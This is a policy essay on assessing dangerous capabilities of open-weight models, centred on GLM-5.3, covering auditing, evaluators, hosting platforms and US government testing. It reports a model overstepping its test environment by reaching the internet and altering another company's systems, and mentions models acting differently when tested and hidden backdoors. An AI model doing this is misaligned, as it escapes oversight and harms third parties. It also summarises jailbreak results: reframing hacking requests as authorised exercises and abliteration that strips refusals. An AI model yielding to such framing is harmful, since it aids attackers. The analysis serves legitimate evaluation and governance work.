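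The revised version also dealt with errors in the test problems, which disclosure would never have exposed. In June 2026, Epoch reported errors in 42% of them. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Publishing such a large correction is embarrassing, but it should make people trust the new version more. Errors can also be harder to catch in a held-out test. Epoch had published only 12 of the problems, so few outsiders could have noticed that so many of the rest were faulty.

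### Asking a rival to repeat the test

A second opinion is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the earlier example, a warning from one careful assessor raises the listener's belief from 10% to 50%. If a second, equally careful assessor independently reaches the same conclusion, the belief should rise to 90%. If the second assessor reuses the same faulty test, the belief should stay close to 50%.

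The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways for outsiders to check a developer's results. They can rerun its tests with the same instructions and scoring, which may expose programming mistakes or a score that depends heavily on one phrase in the instructions. They can review the design and ask, for example, whether a hacking puzzle measures the ability to attack a real network or merely skill at puzzles. They can also use their own methods. An important result needs both a rerun to catch mistakes in how the test was run and a design review to catch a test that measures the wrong thing. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, because repeating everything would take too many resources.

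A rival is a good candidate to check an assessment because it would gain from finding a mistake, so confirming the result would go against its interest. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 were partly like this, since they showed that a competitor's free model was almost as successful at attacks as Anthropic's own restricted one. But a rival may also exaggerate small faults, or stay silent about a result it confirmed but disliked. Both sides could agree beforehand that the rival will publish whatever it finds.

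Others can also check an assessor's stated uncertainty if it is a probability for a specific event, whereas no outcome could disprove a statement that a model "may be dangerous". Suppose an assessor gives an 80% chance that somebody will get the model to complete a certain task within six months. Over many such forecasts, the events should happen about four times in five. After a few years, listeners could estimate the assessor's error rates from its record instead of guessing them from its interests.

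### Proposed levels of assurance

Two proposals from January 2026 are meant to show readers at a glance how much checking an assessment is based on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, also the lead author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, worked on policy at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits.

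At level 1, an auditor examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company says. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens this to the outside testing that AI companies already arrange. At level 2, auditors use more private information and examine the company's practices as a whole. Brundage and his co-authors want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but their paper acknowledges that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

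In an April interview with Lawfare, Brundage discussed deception as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced exhaust fumes only during them. An AI company could give auditors a safer version of its model than the one its customers use. That trick doesn't work with an open-weight model, because the auditor can test the published file. The model might still behave differently when it detects a test, and a hidden backdoor might not show up.

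Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors be required to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Auditors would state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and an audit would lapse when those conditions changed. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Judging by the results in Gujarat, this should come first, because under disclosure rules and standard terms alone, companies would still pay their own auditors.

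Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, concentrate on what a developer lets outside testers see. They propose three access levels, meant to clarify the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to provide:

| Access level | The model | Information about it |
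|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Testers ask questions and read the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Testers also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial |
| AL3 | Testers see everything inside the model and can fine-tune it | Comprehensive |

The time available for testing is a separate matter. UK AISI and another outside tester had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days.

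An open-weight model doesn't match any single row. From the day of release, everyone has AL3 access to the model and as much time as they like. But if the developer doesn't share information about its training data and its own test results, outsiders may have little more than AL1 information. An assessor of open-weight models should therefore report access to the model and information about it separately. Neither scheme has a level for combined capability. A high assurance level would show that a developer had described its model and practices honestly, but not what someone else could build with the model.

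Other work is less advanced. Charnock and colleagues cite AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, but note that it doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* sets out a 2026 programme to examine how assessors could demonstrate competence, independence and legitimacy. The organisation's working group, which includes people from companies, charities and UK AISI, plans to produce a roadmap for policymakers, so it may be some time before anyone can hold assessors to its conclusions.

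### The trouble with publishing everything

Most of these methods work by letting other people inspect the assessment, but an assessor of dangerous capabilities has two strong reasons to keep parts of it secret. First, published questions can no longer serve as a held-out test. Second, attackers could use a detailed public ranking of released models by hacking ability to choose which one to download. If the assessor also described the best modified copy, the harness and the settings, attackers would have instructions to follow.

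How much a ranking adds depends on who reads it. Professional criminals can run their own comparisons or ask on forums, and developers advertise their models' coding and hacking scores anyway. Casual attackers would gain more, because they might otherwise waste weeks on a weak model. Defenders need much of the same information to decide which attacks to prepare for. A broad finding, such as that the best released models can now break into poorly maintained networks, therefore seems worth publishing, but the exact method usually isn't, at least while the targets remain vulnerable. However, if an assessor always says the evidence is too dangerous to show, readers can't tell whether the assessor is honest.

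### Ways to show the evidence safely

One compromise is to publish in tiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators read the full one. For an open-weight model, the public version could give the conclusion, the margin of error, the attacker's assumed budget and skill, and the number of systems tried. Security teams could get the attack itself if they need it to make repairs. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and people who get only the summary still have to trust those who saw the rest.

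Readers who see only part of an assessment would have better grounds for trusting it if the full version went to reviewers with opposing interests. A panel might include someone from the developer, someone from a competitor and a scientist who works for neither. Each would publish a short statement saying whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under confidentiality agreements, and Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as reading rooms on the company's premises, staff screening and logs of who opened which file. Choosing the panel is the hard part. If the assessor picks it, sceptics will suspect the same bias as before, so an assigning body like the one in Gujarat's scheme would be useful here too.

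Delayed release suits some subjects better than others. An assessor can publish a hacking test after programmers have fixed the software flaws it exploits and most users have installed the fixes. It can also retire a set of questions once it has written new ones, so that outsiders can check the old set for mistakes and judge whether the earlier scores were credible. But the decisions that depended on those scores may have been made long before then. Delay helps much less in biology, because instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous for as long as the pathogen does.

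An assessor can easily prove that nobody changed a test after seeing the results by using a cryptographic hash. Before testing begins, the assessor publishes a hash of the questions, the scoring rules and the planned analysis. When it later shows the files to reviewers or releases them, anyone who has them can compute the hash again and compare. The assessor should include a long random number in what it hashes, so that nobody can discover short questions by guessing them and checking the hash. The published hash then keeps the questions secret, but it doesn't show that they are good.

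More ambitious methods would let people verify a result without seeing what produced it. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer in which a program can run on data that the computer's owner can't read. A developer could put a secret model into an enclave and an assessor could add a secret test, and both would learn only the score. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before assessors can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require people to trust the company that designed the chip.

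An assessor can run an open-weight model on its own machines, because only the test is secret. To convince others of the result without revealing the test, it could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof that the published model, identified by its hash, achieved the stated score on the test the assessor had committed to. The proof would rule out an invented score, but not a poor test or too little effort to bring out the model's abilities, which are more likely problems.

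Some tests avoid the conflict because nobody has the answers to leak. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. In a related test, Epoch AI gives models open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt, $300 to spend and 72 hours for each. It lists the problems that anyone has solved, and for some of its own successes it also publishes the full record of the model's work and the proof, which readers can check without relying on Epoch.

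An assessor could use the same idea for programming and other harmless skills that attackers also need. It works badly for the dangerous skills themselves. The nearest equivalent in hacking would be to ask a model to find unknown flaws in widely used software, and each flaw it found could be used in real attacks until someone repaired it.

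## Developers, hosting platforms and independent evaluators as assessors

A competent organisation must apply the methods that make an assessment credible. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo for the Oxford Martin School, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose choosing that organisation by working out first who could write a given test and then who should.

A capable organisation needs to know the subject (virology, for example) and how to draw out a model's abilities, and it needs enough money and access to the model. Some tests require classified information, which private companies can rarely use on a large scale. Thurnherr and colleagues prefer a capable organisation that would produce a good test quickly and is independent enough for the harm at stake. A biased organisation may still be acceptable if a public body could tell whether its test worked.

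They recommend that government institutes write tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work could involve secrets. For trials of whether a model helps people with unclassified biology, they recommend that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require AI companies to write some tests too. They recommend the same for hacking tests that need only ordinary access to a model.

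The memo is about writing tests, but it acknowledges that this overlaps with running them and interpreting the results. It adds that people who test an openly released model need as much access as people who might misuse it. Everyone has that access after release, so the choice of assessor depends more on knowledge, resources, independence and speed. A released model can remain in use for years and has to be retested throughout, so an assessor's ability to continue the work also matters.

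### What only the developer knows

A developer knows what its model was trained on and how the model's skills changed from one unreleased version to the next. Z.ai could watch GLM-5.3's hacking ability rise during training, while outsiders could only compare the finished model with its predecessor. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai added exercises that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. An assessor who knew about these exercises during training could have prepared harder hacking tests before the launch.

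Z.ai did not disclose GLM-5.3's training data or its knowledge cutoff date. Outsiders need that date to test the model on software flaws it can't have read about.

The developer also has the chips, engineers and training software for the most expensive tests, and it can run them before anyone else has the weights. No other private candidate comes close to it in knowledge, resources or speed.

A developer has a conflict of interest, though. It loses sales and attention if it delays a release, while other people bear most of the harm if someone misuses the model. If it writes its own test, it can write one that its model will pass. Thurnherr and colleagues consider this conflict especially serious when governments use the results to regulate.

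A developer may not outlast its model either. According to eWeek, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea said around the launch of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". If the company closed, copies of its models would still work, but the people who knew how it had trained them would have moved on to other jobs.

### One family in 37

Developers could partly make up for their bias by running demanding tests and publishing the results. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Their paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the American research institute RAND, argues that most existing testing practices suit hosted models and miss risks specific to published weights. The paper proposes a set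 of practices called proportional evaluation, numbered PE1 to PE4, to account for those risks.

Only one of the 37 families fulfilled all four practices, and most fulfilled none. The count treats every family equally, though some may have been too weak to worry about, so it doesn't show how much of the danger went untested. It may also miss unpublished tests, which outside reviewers usually can't see. But an unpublished test gives other people no reason to trust the model, and too many families fell short to blame only a few careless companies.

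The result also weakens a common argument for open release, that anyone can examine the weights and find problems, because someone still has to do that work.

### Eleven days with GLM-5.3

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on 14 August 2026, it did more than most developers by announcing that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), he takes the delay as a sign that Chinese developers are getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Wagner knows the field well, but he is not a disinterested observer, because Concordia had written its guide to those risks with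 Z.ai.

The wait lasted eleven days. The Italian company noze reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early. CAISI had taken 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 23 days after the weights did.

During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios, which doesn't name them. Z.ai had also worked with security teams in China to look for flaws in real software. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that they found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had made 53 of these public at launch, so outsiders could check only about 2%. Z.ai had good reason to keep the rest secret, since the projects still had to fix them. This work shows what the model could do for defenders, but not how well the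 safeguards would stop an attacker.

*GLM-5.3*, the notes that Z.ai published with the weights, contains a long table of capability scores, with careful footnotes giving the number of tasks, the harness and the settings. A rival could use these details to repeat or dispute many of the scores. The notes contain no results from the safety tests. By Thurnherr and colleagues' standard, outsiders can verify much of Z.ai's work on capability but not its work on safety.

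Z.ai screened risky requests to its hosted service and monitored the model's work there, but the only safeguards it released with the weights were the refusals it had trained into the model.

Z.ai also offers a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Flash's weights were already out when the full model's were still due. If so, the delay didn't cover the more popular version. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads and the full model had 94,403.

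The delay was still worthwhile because it gave some defenders a head start and set a precedent that other Chinese developers may feel pressure to follow. But it had little value as an assessment, because Z.ai chose the testers and the deadline and didn't publish the testers' safety findings.

### Warnings from a competitor

Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3's refusals held up. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model refused a plainly malicious hacking request, but cooperated 64% of the time when the researchers described the same request as an authorised security exercise. Another simple trick raised this to 92%. An abliterated copy, altered to suppress refusals, cooperated every time. Abliteration also cut the model's refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while its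 general scientific ability stayed about the same.

In another experiment, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack. The researcher worked on it for 20 minutes and the model ran for eight hours, at a cost of $20.40. Anthropic concludes that governments should independently test sufficiently capable models and that developers should put safeguards around those with advanced hacking skills.

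Anthropic would gain from such rules, because they would burden its open-weight competitors more. Its evidence still deserves attention, because anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the refusal tests, and Anthropic's findings about the model's hacking ability broadly matched CAISI's. Anthropic also reports that these techniques did not have the same effect on Claude, but this comparison is less informative because outsiders can't abliterate Claude to see what it would do without its refusals.

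OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it sells hosted models and has also released open-weight ones. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", linking to GLM-5.3's launch page. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had signed the industry letter defending open weights.

### The letter of 24 July

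The letter in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 signatories. They argue that open weights let a hospital or start-up use advanced AI without paying a leading developer for every task, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they say closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to invest in shared data and evaluation tools and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

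Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Jensen Huang, who says he co-wrote the letter, is chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells chips to the people who run open-weight models. Cloud companies rent out those chips, and software firms save money when they can use a free model. The model evaluators Scale, Arena (formerly LMArena) and LMSYS, the academic group that started Arena's leaderboard, also signed. Signing the letter doesn't corrupt their benchmarks, but readers should know that they have taken a position on a policy their results may influence.

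The two camps agree on some points. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of its weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Anthropic accepts that defenders need capable models, and says partners using its restricted Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Amodei's reply to the letter, that open weights might make safeguards harder to develop, is about effects over several years. Testing one model can show how easily its refusals can be removed, but not whether a world with fewer open-weight models would be safer.

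### What a hosting platform can see

Hugging Face makes few of the leading models it distributes, so it has less reason than a developer to assess any one of them favourably. It also has information that evaluators lack, including who uploaded a file, how often people download it and which other models are listed as derived from it. Its page for GLM-5.3 at one point showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Eight days after the release, one set of compressed copies had 74,544 downloads. An assessor with this information could pick out the most important altered versions within a week.

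A hosting platform doesn't know whether someone who downloaded a model ran it, altered it privately or passed it to someone else. Even if the platform removes the file from public view, people keep the copies they already have.

Even removing models consistently is hard. Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to identify models that break their content policies. Hugging Face removed the abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 but still hosts thousands of other abliterated models.

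Simple checks on every upload would probably be affordable. If an automatic test took ten minutes on one chip, the platform would need about 17 chips running constantly to test 2,500 new repositories a day. The largest models need several chips each, so the true number would be higher, but still small for a company of this size. Testing how each model behaved after further training would take more than 800 chips, at eight chip-hours per model. A platform could therefore run simple checks on every model and send a few suspicious or popular ones to a specialist.

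Such a screen would catch careless uploaders more often than determined ones, who could rename a model or distribute it elsewhere. Labelling a model dangerous and leaving it online would help attackers find it, but removing every such model would lose the platform users to less careful sites and deprive researchers of material they need.

### A chip maker buys the library

NVIDIA agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion but had not completed the purchase by late October. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Justice Department officials had asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department may take no action, and NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

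According to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA the year before and has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. NVIDIA has promised to keep the site open to every model builder and not to require the use of its own chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports the worry that NVIDIA could keep this promise and still make models from the site run fastest on its own hardware.

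Owning Hugging Face would give NVIDIA a conflict of interest as an assessor. NVIDIA says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to the platform, so it would be deciding whether to test, label or remove its own models. It would also make those decisions about models that help its competitors. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, came with instructions for running it on Huawei's Ascend chips. If Hugging Face removed the next Z.ai model on safety grounds, many people would suspect a commercial motive even if the decision was right.

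NVIDIA has the money to make Hugging Face a much better assessor, and Huang names safety and model evaluation among the things he wants to improve there. But promises about chips and clouds won't make the site's judgements credible without published rules for removal, a public log of what it removed and why, and an outside body to hear appeals. Researchers can now copy the site's catalogue through its public interface. If NVIDIA restricted that, outsiders would lose their best way to check how it treated different developers' models.

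### Evaluators and their customers

Independent evaluators don't have to sell the model they are testing, but someone has to pay them, and what they measure tends to follow the money:

| Evaluator | What it mainly measures | Who pays | What it lacks for this job |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How long a task a model can finish alone | Donors | Regular tests of Chinese open-weight models |
| Epoch AI | Progress in AI, including the lag of open models | Donors and commissions | A duty to examine any particular model |
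| Artificial Analysis | General ability, speed and price | Business customers | Tests of altered models |
| Scale AI | Whatever its clients need, including hazardous knowledge | AI developers and governments | Distance from developers |
| University groups | Narrow questions that others can repeat | Universities and research grants | Chips for the largest models |
| Concordia AI | Risks from leading models in China and abroad | Consulting clients, among others | Distance from Z.ai |

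METR, an American non-profit, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. RAND's *Canary* describes a project in which RAND and METR develop tests for unreleased models. A large grant from The Audacious Project, a charitable funding programme run by TED, funds the project. Such donors have no model to sell, but the work still depends on developers, who decide whether to share an unreleased model. A commenter in *how far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in 2026 that METR had last evaluated a Chinese model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. That model's time horizon was 58 minutes. METR could have tested the Chinese models that followed without anyone's permission, but it had limited staff and other priorities.

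Epoch AI has used open weights to study a danger directly. Its *Open-weight models* describes a report of 29 October 2026, which found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This finding is more useful to a defender than a score, because it shows that Firefox's makers should shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. The study didn't need to be commissioned, but neither Epoch nor anyone else was obliged to do it.

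Artificial Analysis is faster than either. It had a score for GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights, and it also reports what each model costs to run. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of economically useful tasks. But GLM-5.3 did far better on ExploitBench. Someone assessing hacking risk would therefore be seriously mistaken to treat the two models as equals, though a business choosing a model for office work could do so.

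In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), Scale AI argues for giving companies like itself a larger role. It proposes that governments choose the risks, outside evaluators write and run the tests, and government experts interpret the findings. Scale has worked this way with CAISI since February 2025. In May 2026 it complained that the United States couldn't evaluate a new Chinese model within days, and CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 soon afterwards supports the complaint. The proposal has merit, since few officials can write a good test and few companies have seen classified intelligence. But Scale would win many of the contracts, and its customers include leading AI developers. Meta also bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a government that hired Scale to test one of Meta's many open-weight models would be relying on a company that Meta partly owns.

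Concordia AI has regular contact with Chinese developers, which the American evaluators mostly lack. It also runs a platform that monitors leading models for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai may listen to Concordia's advice because the two have worked together, but that relationship also makes Concordia a poor choice as the only judge of Z.ai's safety tests.

SaferAI, a French non-profit better known for grading companies' risk management, has tested GLM-5.2, as have CAISI and UK AISI. A small organisation's test is most valuable when it can reveal an error in a larger organisation's test, and for that the small organisation needs to publish its harness, settings and budget.

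### Through the interface or from the file

An evaluator can send questions to a model through its developer's service or download the weights and run them. Between 14 and 25 August, outsiders could test GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai's service. Testing through the service shows what customers receive, including the effects of any filter Z.ai has added. If a model's weights will soon be public, such testing can badly underestimate what people will be able to do with it.

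A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it without telling anyone, and then nobody can repeat an earlier experiment. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) gives this as a reason for using only open-weight models. It uses four that run on standard university computers, which is sensible for academics but leaves out the largest models.

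*The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares how researchers use open and closed models. With closed models, researchers almost always just asked questions and studied the answers. Most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its inner workings needed the weights. University groups are therefore well placed to find out why a safeguard fails and whether a change requiring few resources would remove it, even if they work on a small model and someone else has to check the result on a large one.

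A complete assessment of an open-weight model needs tests through the developer's hosted service and tests on the evaluator's own computer. If the model refuses a request through the service but answers it on the evaluator's computer, the difference shows how much protection the service adds. Only the tests through the service measure the product that the developer's customers pay for.

### What the law allows an outsider

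Researchers who attack a hosted model's safeguards may be breaking its terms of service, whereas the owner of an open-weight model has usually given permission in advance. According to noze, the licence for GLM-5.3 follows the widely used MIT licence almost word for word and lets anyone run, alter and redistribute the model. Z.ai's one added condition is that companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review, whose scope Z.ai decides, before selling access to the model. Researchers can remove the model's refusals without a review.

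A licence protects the researcher only from legal action by the developer. Laws on computer misuse, weapons and exports still apply, and under them a test may count as the offence it imitates. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main American hacking law. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or bind other countries. It also concerns access to computers, so it gives little protection to a biologist testing whether an altered model will explain how to make a pathogen.

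Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who don't know what liability they face may accept exploitative contracts with AI companies. They suggest that governments publish clear guidance and that public institutes take on some of the liability while the field is young. They also favour accreditation, which would let a government endorse evaluators without forbidding others to work. For dangerous subjects, an accredited evaluator could receive written permission for a particular test. This arrangement would help established organisations most, and an independent researcher who finds a serious flaw by accident would still have to guess whether reporting it was safe.

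### Many assessors and nobody in charge

Thurnherr and colleagues want a market with many evaluators. Competition could improve the tests, and evaluation could continue if a government institute lost its budget. Several evaluators can also confirm one another's findings, as four did with GLM-5.3.

The Frontier Model Forum also sees a role for outside evaluators. It says that they can complement a company's own testing but not replace it, and that developers may decide when to bring them in and how deeply they look. The developer of an open-weight model has that control only until release.

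But no evaluator in a free market has to test any particular model. Suppose that 40 notable models appear in a year and ten evaluators can each test five. Their 50 tests could cover every model. If each evaluator chose at random, about ten models would go untested. If they all chose from the ten most famous, as the attention given to GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggests they might, the other 30 would go untested.

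More evaluators would shrink this gap only slowly, because they all have the same reasons to choose a famous model. Donors and customers have heard of it, journalists will report the result, and earlier tests provide scores for comparison. An obscure model that someone has fine-tuned for chemistry offers none of these advantages, and no particular evaluator is responsible for testing it, even though it could be dangerous.

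## Governments and international bodies as assessors

A government can order an agency to examine every important model, including the obscure ones that a market of evaluators would probably miss. Unlike most private evaluators, it also has police and intelligence services that know something about who is trying to misuse AI, can pay for tests for as long as people use a released model, and can pass laws that make companies hand over information or stop distributing a file.

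Threat information could help assessors choose which combinations of models and tools to test. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. An assessor who chose combinations by popularity might never have tested that one. Investigators usually learn such details first, and a government could pass them to its testers before they become public.

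The same committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese models. They obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and read some internal evaluation records that few private evaluators could have seen. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in the American economy, though much of the use was hard to track. But foreign readers have to decide how far to trust the evidence, because part of it is in a classified annex and the committees want an American product to win. They headed one set of recommendations "Build the American Alternative".

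A government may have all these advantages and still not give them to the agency that tests models.

### What CAISSI is for

NIST's testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. By October 2026 the centre was called CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's duties have barely changed since 2025.

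According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It assesses American and "adversary" systems, and looks for backdoors and covert influence in the latter. It also assesses the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It represents American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome" regulation, and works with other NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

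This mandate gives foreign readers a reason to discount what CAISI reports about Chinese models. A finding that a Chinese model lags behind American ones helps American companies sell theirs, and a finding that it is dangerous supports restrictions on a competitor. Only a finding that a Chinese model was as good as the American ones and no more dangerous would clearly go against the interests CAISI has to serve. CAISI's duty to look for backdoors also covers only adversaries' systems, so a foreign ministry can't expect it to check an American open-weight model for one.

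When a model's weights are open, a government that doubts another's assessment can download the same file and run its own tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 this way and also found a large rise in hacking ability. Confirmation from a country that is neither an American ally nor a rival would be even more persuasive. But nobody outside CAISI can repeat the parts of its assessments that use private tests, such as PortBench.

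### A small office with few powers

CAISI, the American office, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. On either estimate, CAISI has little money for expensive work. The $900 million search through combinations of 20 models and 15 harnesses, for example, would take its whole budget for 90 years.

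Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

The centre has tried to get faster access to open-weight models. In February 2026, NIST asked which companies could host such models for it, Hansen reported in the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST wanted suppliers that could set up a newly released model quickly, check that it was running correctly, add capacity at short notice and keep no record of the data passing through the service, including the test questions. It hoped to award a contract between April and June. Renting makes sense for an office that needs many chips for a few weeks at a time, but a supplier that also sells access to the model may have an interest in the result.

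CAISSI relies on voluntary agreements to assess closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration. In May the centre announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, but White House officials had the announcement taken down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Developers of open-weight models can also refuse an agreement, but CAISSI can test their models without one once the weights are public.

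*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which rates six arrangements for governing AI, divides accountability into three powers: to observe what the accountable party does, to demand an explanation and to impose consequences. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI as strong on accountability, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. CAISI can observe a released model as closely as it likes, but it can't demand an explanation or impose a penalty. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

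In the same month, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect. CAISI still published its report on GLM-5.2 in July, followed by the joint report on Kimi K3 and, in September, the one on GLM-5.3. All three were about Chinese open-weight models. The reason may be innocent, since a report on published weights can't reveal company secrets the way a report on an unreleased American model could. But if the government publishes mainly on foreign models, readers can't tell whether those models are more dangerous or just reported on more often. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether.

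The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October, The Information reported that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could bring the testers more money and attention, but it would also put them closer to people with a political stake in the results. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry.

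### Should the federal review cover open-weight models?

The June executive order set up a voluntary federal review of powerful models before release. Officials finished the framework for it around 1 August but would not disclose its contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Some details leaked, and *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models were exempt.

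MacCarthy (2026) argues against the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, and attributes it partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a group called the Little Tech Association. His best example is Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet and altered another company's systems during a hacking test on a network that the testing firm Irregular had misconfigured. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The exemption would let version 1.2 avoid a review designed for hosted models, even though Meta could not withdraw it once the weights were public.

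Supporters of the exemption worry that a review would slow small American companies while Chinese developers carried on as before. MacCarthy replies that the government could require models to pass the review before entering the American market, and enforce this through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He accepts that American law would not reach foreign hosts and users, and wants an agreement with China to deal with them. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

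A government review before release would be useful even without the power to block a model, though much of this dispute is about bans. If American developers had to give the government a few weeks with a model before publishing it, software companies and hospitals could use that time to prepare. Chinese developers wouldn't have to comply, but some offer a hosted version before they publish the model, which gives testers a short head start. UK AISI and CAISI used such an interval to test Kimi K3.

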